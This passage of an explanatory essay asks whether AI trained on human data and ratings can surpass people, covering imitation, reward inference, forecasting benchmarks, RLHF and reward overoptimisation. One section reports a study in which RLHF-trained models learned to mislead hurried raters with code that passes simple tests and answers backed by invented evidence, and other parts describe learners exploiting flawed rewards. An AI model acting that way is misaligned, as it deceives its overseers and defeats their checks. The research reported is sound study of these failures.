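In each situation, rₐ and r_b are the rewards the two demonstrators would earn on average, and gₐ and g_b are their shares of the records. On the whole, then, the demonstrator who does better in a situation must supply more of the records for it.

If the trainers had instead used Ben's openings and Anna's endgames, the imitator would have averaged 0.4 instead of 0.8 and done worse than either player.

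Abreu and colleagues tested selection by dividing their invented facts into 5,000 topics and giving their simulated experts different specialities. Each expert had only 1% or 10% of all the facts right. The researchers varied how strictly the experts kept to what they knew. In the strictest setting, an expert who had 90% of a topic's facts right wrote down 90% of those that came up, and an expert who had none of them right wrote down none. In the loosest setting, an expert who had none of a topic's facts right still wrote down 20%. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert had only 1% of all the facts right. It was more accurate when the experts kept more strictly to their specialities.

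Real writing works this way on some subjects but not others. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, argued that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know. A model therefore answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, but it also answers questions about astrology like an astrologer. On conspiracy theories, party politics and pseudoscience, the people who write most may be among the least accurate, so a model that imitated them could do worse than the average person.

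Developers often train a language model further, this time to imitate answers written by paid workers, who are usually not specialists. This improves most test scores, but Cunningham suggested that it may also make the model worse at giving the niche information that only an expert would have.

### Combining what no one person knows

Voting and selection can only produce answers that at least one demonstrator gave. Cunningham's mathematical model includes a case where an imitator correctly answers a question that none of its demonstrators could.

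One tomato grower has recorded a yield of 15 kilograms with extra water and fertiliser, and 9 kilograms with fertiliser alone. Another has recorded 15 kilograms with both, and 11 with extra water alone. Neither grower has tried leaving out both. If the two effects add up, extra water raises the yield by 6 kilograms and fertiliser by 4, so plants that get neither should yield 5. Each grower knows only one of these effects, so neither can work this out alone. An imitator trained on both sets of records could predict this yield if it assumed that the effects add up.

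The imitator's answer depends heavily on that assumption. If plants that get neither water nor fertiliser die, the right answer is 0, but nothing in the records would show this. A system can therefore combine people's knowledge correctly only if its way of generalising fits the subject.

Abreu and colleagues call this *skill generalization*, and in their experiments it was much harder than voting or selection. Suppose one expert knows where a novelist was born and another knows who is mayor of that town. Only someone with both facts can name the mayor of the novelist's birthplace. The researchers trained a language model with about a billion weights on paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 examples of two-step facts that one expert could have combined alone. They then asked it two-step questions that no single expert could answer.

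The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for guessing based on which names tended to occur together. It had learned the single facts almost perfectly but lacked the ability to combine them. More varied wording in the single-fact paragraphs raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate name before answering raised it above 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns combination back into selection, because the model can now answer each step from a fact that some expert knew. An imitator may therefore be unable to combine facts even when its training data contains all of them.

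### Patterns and judgments that people can't state

Cunningham lists five ways in which an imitator could beat people. Three of them, which he calls noise, specialization and interpolation, closely match the mechanisms that Abreu and colleagues tested. The other two do not require several demonstrators.

One reason a system can outperform its demonstrators is that a computer may start with better assumptions about which kinds of pattern to expect. Suppose that astronomers have recorded the position of Venus for years without noticing a cycle in the data. A language model trained on their writing might learn the cycle, because knowing the cycle helps predict the next recorded position. Cunningham expects the model's answer to depend on the prompt. If asked where Venus will be in June, it should answer as the astronomers would, using their faulty theory. But it should follow the true pattern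 when asked to complete a sentence reporting an observation made in June.

The other is *tacit knowledge*, which people use in their judgments but can't put into words. Someone may recognise a persuasive speech at once without being able to write one or explain what makes it persuasive. If a computer learned to predict that person's judgments, it could search through many possible speeches for the one she would judge most persuasive. The search is needed in addition to imitation, because a computer that only imitated her speeches would write as badly as she does.

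Cunningham also distinguishes several standards for "superhuman". The easiest is to have a smaller average error than a typical person. A harder one is to beat the best single person across all the questions. The hardest is to beat whoever is best at each question, such as a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects. He argues that removing noise and combining specialists could meet every standard except the hardest, which would require interpolation, better assumptions or tacit knowledge. As of 2023, he had not found a clear example of a question that a language model could answer accurately and no human could.

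### Working out the goal and then pursuing it

Demonstrations can also reveal what people were trying to do, even if they did it badly. Suppose a simulated robot makes three clumsy runs of 2, 4 and 6 metres in the same time. An imitator would learn to cover some distance in that range. But a learner that knew the longer runs were better could guess that the goal was to go fast, then practise going faster than any of the three.

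*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced a method called T-REX that works this way. It starts with demonstrations that somebody has ranked from worse to better. A neural network gives a score to each moment of a demonstration, and the scores add up to a total, S. Training adjusts the network so that better demonstrations get higher totals, using the formula

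probability that demonstration B is better than demonstration A = e^S(B) / (e^S(A) + e^S(B)).

If B's total exceeds A's by 2, for example, the formula gives an 88% chance that B is better. Once the network's scores fit the rankings, T-REX uses them as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. The learner can then try behaviour that appears in none of the demonstrations and keep whatever scores higher.

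The researchers tested T-REX on three simulated robots, using only mediocre demonstrations. On two of them, a running robot called HalfCheetah and a one-legged robot called Hopper, the learned policies did significantly better than the demonstrations at every level of demonstration quality tested. For comparison, the researchers also trained an ordinary imitator on only the best available demonstrations.

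These results show that mediocre demonstrations can be enough to identify a goal, but not that pure imitation can go beyond the demonstrators. The ranking is a form of instruction, because it indicates which behaviour was better. The learner then improves by trial and error against a reward. That reward is not grounded, since it comes from a person's ranking of past runs, and the network has to extrapolate how that person would judge anything better. T-REX is therefore compatible with Silver and Sutton's claim that imitation alone is not enough.

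The ranking matters because a learner can't tell from demonstrations alone which changes would be improvements. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) studies learners that receive only correct answers and have to find a policy that earns as much reward as the demonstrator's. It shows that they can do this without copying how often the demonstrator gives each answer, if the true reward belongs to a limited set of candidates. But the result doesn't guarantee that they can outperform the demonstrator.

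Later methods can work with even poorer demonstrations, but they need other information to compensate. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), the demonstrations were only gestures towards a goal, with nothing picked up or placed. From these, a system inferred that a robot arm should pick up an object and place it at the goal. After reinforcement learning on the inferred reward, the arm scored 0.82 on a measure of how close it came to the goal, compared with 0.90 using the true reward and 0 or less for every imitation method. But the system needed training examples labelled with rewards. When those examples didn't cover the situations a policy might reach, it sometimes inferred a reward that a learner could exploit without doing the task.

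A learner can also get its reward from a source other than the demonstrations and use the demonstrations only as guidance. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this approach to observations of suboptimal experts. It argues that methods which treat the expert as optimal limit the learner with an unchecked assumption. Dropping that assumption also makes more data usable, since records of imperfect behaviour are cheaper and easier to collect. How far the learner surpasses the expert then depends on the reward and on its own practice.

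### Where the new ceiling lies

Even without reward or rankings, an imitator can outperform its best demonstrator through voting, selection and combination. Its limit is therefore what the demonstrators' records jointly contain, rather than the ability of the best individual. This includes conclusions that follow from the records but that nobody has drawn, as long as the system generalises in a way that reaches them. Abreu and colleagues say that their account does not cover *skill discovery*, and none of their experiments required a skill whose ingredients were missing from the training data.

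A system that imitates people can keep errors they all share, even when the records hold the information needed to correct them. Dawes describes a study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors examined the patients' biopsies, recorded what they saw as numerical features, and then rated the overall severity of each case. These ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. According to Kaufmann and Wittmann, formulas that imitated the three doctors did no better than the doctors themselves. Averaging the three doctors' ratings would hardly have helped either, since none of them predicted survival with any real accuracy.

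But the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival once Einhorn fitted a formula to the patients' survival times. A system trained only on the doctors' overall ratings would have repeated their mistake. One that also learned from records of how long each patient lived could have corrected it, without treating patients or learning by trial and error.

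## Whether predicting human writing takes more than human ability

The survival times in Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease recorded how long the patients lived, not how well anyone had judged their cases. A doctor can record that a patient lived for fourteen months by looking up two dates, but predicting that number from the biopsy requires some knowledge of the disease. Similarly, much human writing reports things the writer observed, and a language model in pre-training has to predict those reports without having made the observations.

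In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, argued that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models.) If he is right, training can reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the training data.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky's simplest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The author of the line "8,633, 89, 97" picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them. A model predicts text from left to right, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict what comes next. A little trial division is enough for a number this small. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no publicly known method can factor the product in a practical amount of time.

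This is consistent with the theorem that an idealised imitator cannot outperform its demonstrators. The theorem measures demonstrators' performance by what they wrote, and the author of the list got every factor right because he had chosen the factors first. A perfect imitator of his list-writing could factor numbers that he couldn't.

The results section of a scientific paper is a more realistic case. Suppose the methods section explains that researchers gave 200 patients a drug and measured their blood pressure after eight weeks. The researchers can write that it fell by 9 points because they measured it. A model has to predict the 9 from information about the drug, the dose and the patients. If it could do this reliably, it would be better at forecasting trials than the researchers, who ran the trial because they didn't know the answer.

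Yudkowsky applies the argument to human mistakes as well. A model lowers its cross-entropy by predicting which mistake a particular writer will make, but it need not be prone to that mistake itself, just as an actress who knows someone well can reproduce his mistakes on stage without being prone to them. Writers also have more time, perhaps an hour for a rap verse, while the model has to predict each word with a fixed and fairly small number of computing steps.

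Some text on the internet also records what machines did, such as the many games between chess engines like Stockfish, which play far better than any person. People may have uploaded these games, but a model would need to play chess better than any human to predict the moves well. This is less surprising than the prime numbers example, because the engines are already above human level, so a model that only copied them would be too.

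Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the argument in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a model trained on texts written up to 1601 that has to predict each position of Mars in Tycho Brahe's journal. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the network helped it predict when Mars would appear to reverse direction in the sky, even though Tycho himself never discovered the laws behind the motion. Cunningham's example of the astronomers and Venus works the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training on human data is enough to surpass people "in principle", though in early 2025 they thought that existing language models had not quite done so.

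### Whether a finite model learns what the target rewards

These examples show that cross-entropy can keep falling after a model reaches human level, but not that any actual model will get that far. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objected that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach, which depends on the system's size and design. Another replied that Yudkowsky only meant that the target keeps rewarding improvement past human level. On that reading he is right, but the same is true of almost any task. Computing the digits of pi has no human-level stopping point either, and training a network to do it doesn't guarantee that it will learn how.

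As a rough guide, the more a skill lowers a model's cross-entropy, the more likely the model is to learn it. Cross-entropy can be measured in bits, where a fair coin toss contributes one bit. A model that can't factor has to guess a 300-digit prime more or less digit by digit, at about 3.3 bits per digit, so each line of the list adds about 1,000 bits. If the training data contained 1,000 such lines, learning to factor would save a million bits. But if the total for all the data were 20 trillion bits, that would be an improvement of one part in 20 million. Training also works by small adjustments that each have to lower the cross-entropy a little, and half a factoring method doesn't help predict any digits. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't learn to factor when the primes are large.

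Forecasting experiments is a more promising skill for a model to learn, although the gain from each paper is tiny. Suppose a study can come out in one of two ways. If a forecaster is right 60% of the time, and gives her predictions that level of confidence, her average loss is 0.97 bits. If she improves to 80%, and her confidence rises to match, her loss falls to 0.72 bits. That is a gain of a quarter of a bit, in a paper whose other words might add 15,000 bits of loss. A small network would probably gain more by learning the field's vocabulary. But forecasting, unlike factoring, can improve gradually. There are also millions of papers, and the knowledge that helps to predict a result helps to predict much of the surrounding text.

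Good predictions don't always require understanding the cause. A model could predict the position of Mars fairly well by adding more circles to the old Earth-centered astronomy, as astronomers did for centuries. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies have failed to apply Newtonian mechanics.

### Forecasting the results of studies

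Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested whether models had learned to forecast results. Their test, BrainBench, had 200 cases based on abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each case, neuroscientists wrote a second version of the abstract that changed the finding, such as from a decrease to an increase, but kept the background and methods. The task was to pick the real abstract.

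The researchers calculated the average probability that each model gave to the words of each version and counted the more probable version as the model's choice, instead of asking it which version was real. The test therefore used the same quantity that pre-training improves. Fifteen models were right 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 50% for guessing. Among answers from the neuroscientists who rated their own expertise highest (the top fifth), 66.2% were right.

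Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and the models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones. A small model that the researchers trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out the test abstracts, also beat the experts. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences with the findings, so they must have been using the background and methods rather than just picking out altered sentences that sounded odd.

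Two results fit Yudkowsky's argument particularly well. Models with only pre-training did 2 to 4 percentage points better than the same models did after further training for conversation. Also, how hard a case was for the models correlated only weakly (0.15) with how hard it was for people. If the models had only copied the experts' judgement, they should have struggled with the same cases.

Still, BrainBench is easier than forecasting an experiment before anyone has run it. Scientists usually write an abstract's opening sentences after they know the result, and those sentences may hint at it. The study also compared the models with individual experts, who each judged about six cases, rather than with a team that had time to read the literature. The models may have won largely by pooling what many papers say, which can outperform individuals even if people could have made each prediction.

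*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models forecast the results of AI research. The models read descriptions of two competing methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and predicted which had done better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, was right about half the time, and other leading models did little better even when they could search earlier papers. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older comparisons and combined it with a paper search, and this system was right on 77% of 1,585 new comparisons.

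The training data for those 6,000 comparisons recorded which method had won, not which one experts had expected to win. So the model learned from written records, without running any experiments, and was not copying anyone's forecasts. The contrast with the untrained model is also what the small-gain objection would lead one to expect. When the outcome was a few words in a long paper, pre-training left the model with little usable forecasting skill. When predicting the outcome became the whole task, a few thousand examples were enough. (Some of the skill may have been there already, as Wen and colleagues suggest, since the same training raised an older and weaker model only from 45% to 54%.)

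It is less clear whether the system beat human experts. On 45 comparisons in language processing, it was right on 29, while a majority vote among five specialists was right on 22. When the researchers counted only the best-performing specialist for each topic, the human score rose to 27, two behind the system. This method favors the specialists, because the researchers picked them after seeing the results. On 35 unpublished ideas, which could not have been in its training data, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

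A later test across the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), found no general advantage for models. It used 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Each question described an experiment and asked for its outcome, sometimes as multiple choice but often as an explanation or a number. Fifteen models scored between 14% and 26% without web access. Specialists in the matching subfields, three quarters of them with doctorates, scored about 20%.

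The specialists were much better than the models at judging when they could make a prediction. Their accuracy was about 5% on questions they considered impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered easiest to answer in advance. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the question. The specialists' ratings were even a better guide than the models' own ratings to which questions the models would get right.

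On BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more often right when they were more confident. But Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the probabilities inside the model, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. The models in *SciPredict*, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had also been trained a lot after pre-training. Its results are therefore weak evidence about what prediction alone can teach, though they show that the models' large lead on BrainBench does not extend to forecasting experiments in general.

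### Models that have read nothing recent

Silver and Sutton's thought experiment about a system trained on the thought of an earlier age can now be partly tested. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to forget everything after 1930 doesn't work reliably, because later knowledge still affects its answers. Several groups have instead trained models from scratch on old text.

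One of the largest is talkie. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that it has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion words and word pieces of English text meant to date from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured the probability it assigned to each one. The descriptions became harder for it to predict for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then the difficulty levelled off. Talkie's ability to anticipate events thus appears to decline the further ahead they are, as a person's would.

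Levine and colleagues also want to know whether such a model can make discoveries that people made after its cutoff. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. They name patents and papers as possible tests, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but report no such discovery by talkie.

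They did test whether talkie could learn to program, although nobody had built a digital computer by 1930. The prompt contained a few short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and the model had 100 attempts at each new problem. Its only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best of them, it was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models trained on the same kind of text improved slowly with size, but all of them were far behind models trained on the web.

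If talkie failed, we would learn little about larger models, because it was trained on much less text than current commercial models, and much of that text is full of scanning errors. A success would be hard to interpret too, because modern text leaks into the data through wrongly dated documents and later footnotes. Talkie has learned that Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, for example, and it has learned something about the United Nations. To measure this leakage, *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and counts correct answers about events after a model's cutoff as signs of leakage. Recent scientific text is easier to date, and *SciTBERT* (2026) introduces a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2025. These models could be used to test whether papers published up to a given year help to predict the next year's findings.

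Another project, GPT-1900, comes closer to Hassabis's question but uses more than prediction. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, its developer first trained it on text from before 1900, then used reinforcement learning to make it reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as radioactive decay. This version scored 0.58 on the project's physics test, but that doesn't show that a model could make the discovery by predicting old text alone. The developer also helped the model by choosing the observations, since physicists in 1900 did not know which of their many unexplained results would overturn the old theory.

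### Copying a learner without copying the learning

A person who set out to discover general relativity would spend years learning and discarding ideas. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks an imitator can't reproduce this process. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), he accepts that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could, but his argument is about the networks that people can actually build. It has three main premises.

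1. Real learners, such as people and self-play programs, keep changing the connections or weights that store what they know, and can build new concepts on top of earlier ones without anyone showing them how.
2. Once an imitator's training has ended, its weights are fixed. It can copy further learning only in its *activations*, the temporary numbers that it computes as it reads the text in front of it.
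3. In practice, those activations can't reproduce the effect of millions of changes to a learner's weights.

An imitator can therefore copy what a learner does at a given stage, but not the long process of learning more.

Byrnes illustrates this with a program that learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is trained to predict the program's moves as the program improves over a million steps. Its trainers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes expects it to play like the program, but not to keep improving over the next 10 million moves and find strategies absent from its training data. He argues that the only way to know where millions of steps of learning lead is to carry them out, and that a system that does so is no longer just imitating. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate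 someone before or after they spend a month studying a branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning that happens during that month.

The main difficulty for this argument is *in-context learning*, in which a model gets better at a task by using material in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Talkie's Python programs are a simple example. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight changes. He also accepts that future models might match what human geniuses could work out in a minute, but he doubts that in-context learning can match what they could work out in a century. He proposes a test: train a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts the model would fail on hard questions that the books don't answer directly.

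His reason is that the ideas build on each other. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices, and a transformer can take only a limited number of such steps at once because it passes each piece of text through a limited number of layers. A student stuck on page 200 can go back and study for a month until she understands it, while the model's weights stay the same from one word to the next.

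In the most persistent reply to Byrnes's post, a commenter argued that a model can write notes. After working out what a matrix is, it could write an explanation suited to its own way of processing text, then start from that explanation at the next step. This gets around the limit on layers, because the result of one pass becomes the input to the next. Byrnes answered that such notes are just additional textbook material, and that no textbook could make eigenvectors clear in a single pass to a model with no training in linear algebra. The commenter conceded that current models would fail the test, but thought that reinforcement learning might teach later ones to write notes that work. Neither had experimental evidence to settle the question.

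Other commenters argued that the limit Byrnes described applies to transformers, not to imitation in general. They said a network that carried a large, changeable memory from one step to the next could in principle copy another system's learning, with the memory serving as the weights. Byrnes agreed that this was possible in principle but didn't believe that anyone could train such a network to do it in practice.

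Some researchers have tried to get around the problem by training networks on complete records of other programs learning, so that the networks might learn how to learn. Byrnes objects that these studies confuse learning how to learn with learning the teacher's final tricks. Someone who watches a friend beat a video game in an hour may then beat it in five minutes, but only because he has seen the solution. A fair test would use records that stop before the teacher has finished improving, and check whether the student keeps improving past that point. One commenter cited a study that seemed to show this, then agreed that he had misread its graph. Another reported that a network with a carried-over memory learned from 50-step records how to choose between options with unknown payoffs and kept learning up to step 100, though this is a much simpler problem than inventing a field of mathematics.

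If Byrnes is right, an imitator with fixed weights couldn't work out everything that follows from its training data. It could combine familiar ideas in new ways and outperform any individual, but it couldn't reach conclusions that depend on a long series of new concepts. He says this doesn't mean language models are stupid or can never lead to superintelligence. This limit doesn't apply to systems whose developers keep updating the weights with new results.

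Talkie's Python test resembles Byrnes's linear algebra test, since the model had to use concepts missing from its training data. Byrnes would expect the poor results, while the slow improvement with model size gives some support to his critics. But the prompts contained a few example programs and no textbook, so the test couldn't show whether a model can build up a new subject from an explanation of it.

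## Learning from human instruction and ratings

A system can also learn from people who rate its outputs instead of demonstrating the task. Training makes highly rated outputs more probable. Because raters only have to recognise good work, the system isn't necessarily limited by their own skill at the task, though it might be limited by how well they can judge its outputs.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

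In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used ratings to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. People find it hard to demonstrate movements for a body so unlike their own, and there was no obvious formula for rewarding a backflip. So the researchers watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the robot and picked the clip they preferred. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

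In this method, people compare clips of the robot's attempts while it keeps trying things, and a second neural network, the *reward model*, learns at the same time to predict which clip people will prefer. The reward model scores every clip, and reinforcement learning uses that score as the reward. People can therefore skip most of what the system does, and in these experiments they gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions.

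The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, the one that T-REX fits to ranked demonstrations. Only the difference between two outputs' scores, r(A) and r(B), matters:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose raters choose A over B 75% of the time. The formula gives that probability when A's score is 1.1 higher than B's, so training pushes their scores about that far apart. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

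Developers of chatbots apply the method to pairs of written answers and call it *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

### What raters can recognise

Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover better strategies that its raters underappreciate. With unlimited ratings and perfect training, a system would learn to produce whatever its raters rate highest. If they always preferred the better of two outputs, the system would learn to produce the best output it could, even if none of them could have produced it. If they preferred a flawed output to a sound one, the system would learn to produce the flawed one, even if the raters would have done better themselves.

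Jokes, for example, are easier to judge than to write. Suppose a model and a rater each write a really funny cartoon caption once in 100 attempts. If the model writes 100 captions, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is really funny, and the rater only has to recognize it. Training on her choices could then teach the model to write such captions much more often than she does.

People also seem to judge captions fairly consistently. *The New Yorker* runs a weekly caption contest, and in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025), five experts on the contest chose the funnier caption in each of 100 pairs and largely agreed with one another. The most accurate was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former chief cartoon editor, and a model the researchers trained to rank captions did only slightly worse. But the captions in each pair were far apart in the contest's rankings, such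 as 1st and 1000th, so the test doesn't show how well anyone can tell a very good caption from the best one. Jokes are also unusual because laughter is the outcome that matters. A rater who reports that a caption made her laugh is like the person who reports that the cake was tasty, so Silver and Sutton would count her rating as grounded.

A rater may understand every step of a long proof and still miss the one that is false. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians tested AI systems on ten research problems in a project called First Proof. OpenAI (2026) at first believed its model's proof for the second problem was probably correct, but decided it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis. Scientific American reported that in the organisers' own tests, AI systems wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. If raters reward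 every proof in which they find no error, a model can raise its score by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to find. In such cases, the limit on what a model can learn from ratings depends on how much checking the raters do, and a second group of experts can raise that limit.

More checking may not help when a winning chess move looks bad, like the queen sacrifice that the coach mistook for a blunder. Suppose the sacrifice wins 70% of games and a safer move wins 55%, but four out of five masters prefer the safer move. The reward model will score the sacrifice about 1.4 lower, and asking more masters would only add evidence for the wrong order. Silver and Sutton's example of what ratings would miss is AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, which discovered new strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play. People's adoption of those strategies suggests that "impenetrable"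 is too strong, because masters who have seen a sacrifice win 20 games will rate it higher. But somebody has to play those games first, and the masters are then learning from outcomes.

### Answers that only look better

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when raters miss errors. The researchers trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged the outputs, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for judging correctly.

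Training raised people's approval rate by 6 to 9 percentage points for the questions and 14 points for the programs, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. People also became worse at spotting errors. In one version of the question task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points.

In the programming experiment, the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed that people usually checked a program by running two or three simple tests. The model learned to write programs that passed people's tests but failed harder ones, and its code became more difficult to read. On the question task, the other model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

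The models were small, with about 7 billion weights each, and had learned to exploit the limits of judges who were in a hurry. They had not gone beyond what human judges could check, because other people had worked out the correct answers without a time limit.

### How over-optimisation grows

A reward model adds errors of its own because it predicts how people would rate outputs they haven't seen. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the reward model learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training. A program trained with this model to play the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. People could correct such mistakes by comparing new clips of the program's play throughout training.

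Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of the raters and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then trained language models to score well on the smaller ones. As training went on, the true reward rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

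They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting policy by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, K. This is the average, over the outputs of the trained model, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each output has become. Writing d for the square root of K, they found that

true reward = d(α − βd) when the reward model picks the best of n answers, and

true reward = d(α − β log d) with reinforcement learning.

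α is how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β is how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. If α is 1, β is 0.25, and the reward model picks the best of n answers, the true reward peaks at 1 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.75 when n is 22,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results, but reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

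One reason for the shortfall is that choosing the highest-scoring answers selects for large scoring errors in their favour as well as for quality. Gao and colleagues showed that if these errors were simple random noise, such selection would slow the rise in true reward but never reverse it. The fall must therefore have another cause, such as errors that are not random in this way.

Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their mathematical model,

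gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They tested the relation with up to 300,000 comparisons, and curves of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

The relation implies that developers should let a model move further from its starting policy only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows. It also implies steeply diminishing returns. Ignoring p, doubling the gain possible with 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. The bound keeps rising as people add comparisons, though, so it doesn't set a fixed ceiling.

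In both studies, the labels followed the true reward, except for random noise that Aouad and colleagues added in some tests. The losses therefore came from reward models learning imperfectly from good judges. More comparisons can reduce that problem, but they can't correct the chess masters' shared mistake about the sacrifice.

### Errors that cancel out

Neural networks can learn even when most of their labels are wrong, if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. For pictures of a 7, about 11 of every 101 labels were 7, and each of the other digits appeared about 10 times. The best network still got 91% of new digits right. The correct label was still the most common, so the network could learn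 it despite the errors, much as a majority vote removes independent errors.

The researchers also made some wrong labels more common than others, since people usually make some mistakes more often than others. Accuracy stayed high as long as the correct label was at least slightly more common than any wrong one. But noisier labels required more data. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50.

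Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a similar result for labeling errors spread evenly across the wrong categories. With enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the error rate with k categories is below (k − 1)/k, which is 90% for the ten digits.

Random errors by raters mainly raise the cost of labeling, but a network that learns only from their labels will learn any mistake that most of them share.

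### Students that outperform weaker teachers

However, a language model has already learned a great deal in pre-training before it learns from raters' labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether this knowledge lets a model outperform a teacher that makes systematic errors. They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small language model as the teacher in place of people.

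First they trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do. Their measure of success was

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

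If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the copy. A student that only equals its teacher scores 0.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on the teacher's labels |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About 0.5 for GPT-4 with a teacher at the level of GPT-2 |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, and above 0.4 for some teachers closer to the student's level |
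| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Students outperformed their teachers in nearly every setting. Burns and colleagues suggest that the larger model already had much of the ability it needed, so the labels mainly had to specify the task. On the language questions, results improved when they also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradicted the teacher's. With the weakest teachers and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

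Too much training on the teacher's labels can undo the benefit. A student that fitted unlimited labels perfectly would also copy the teacher's errors and recover none of the gap. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory, and adds that the weak teacher must itself generalise well.

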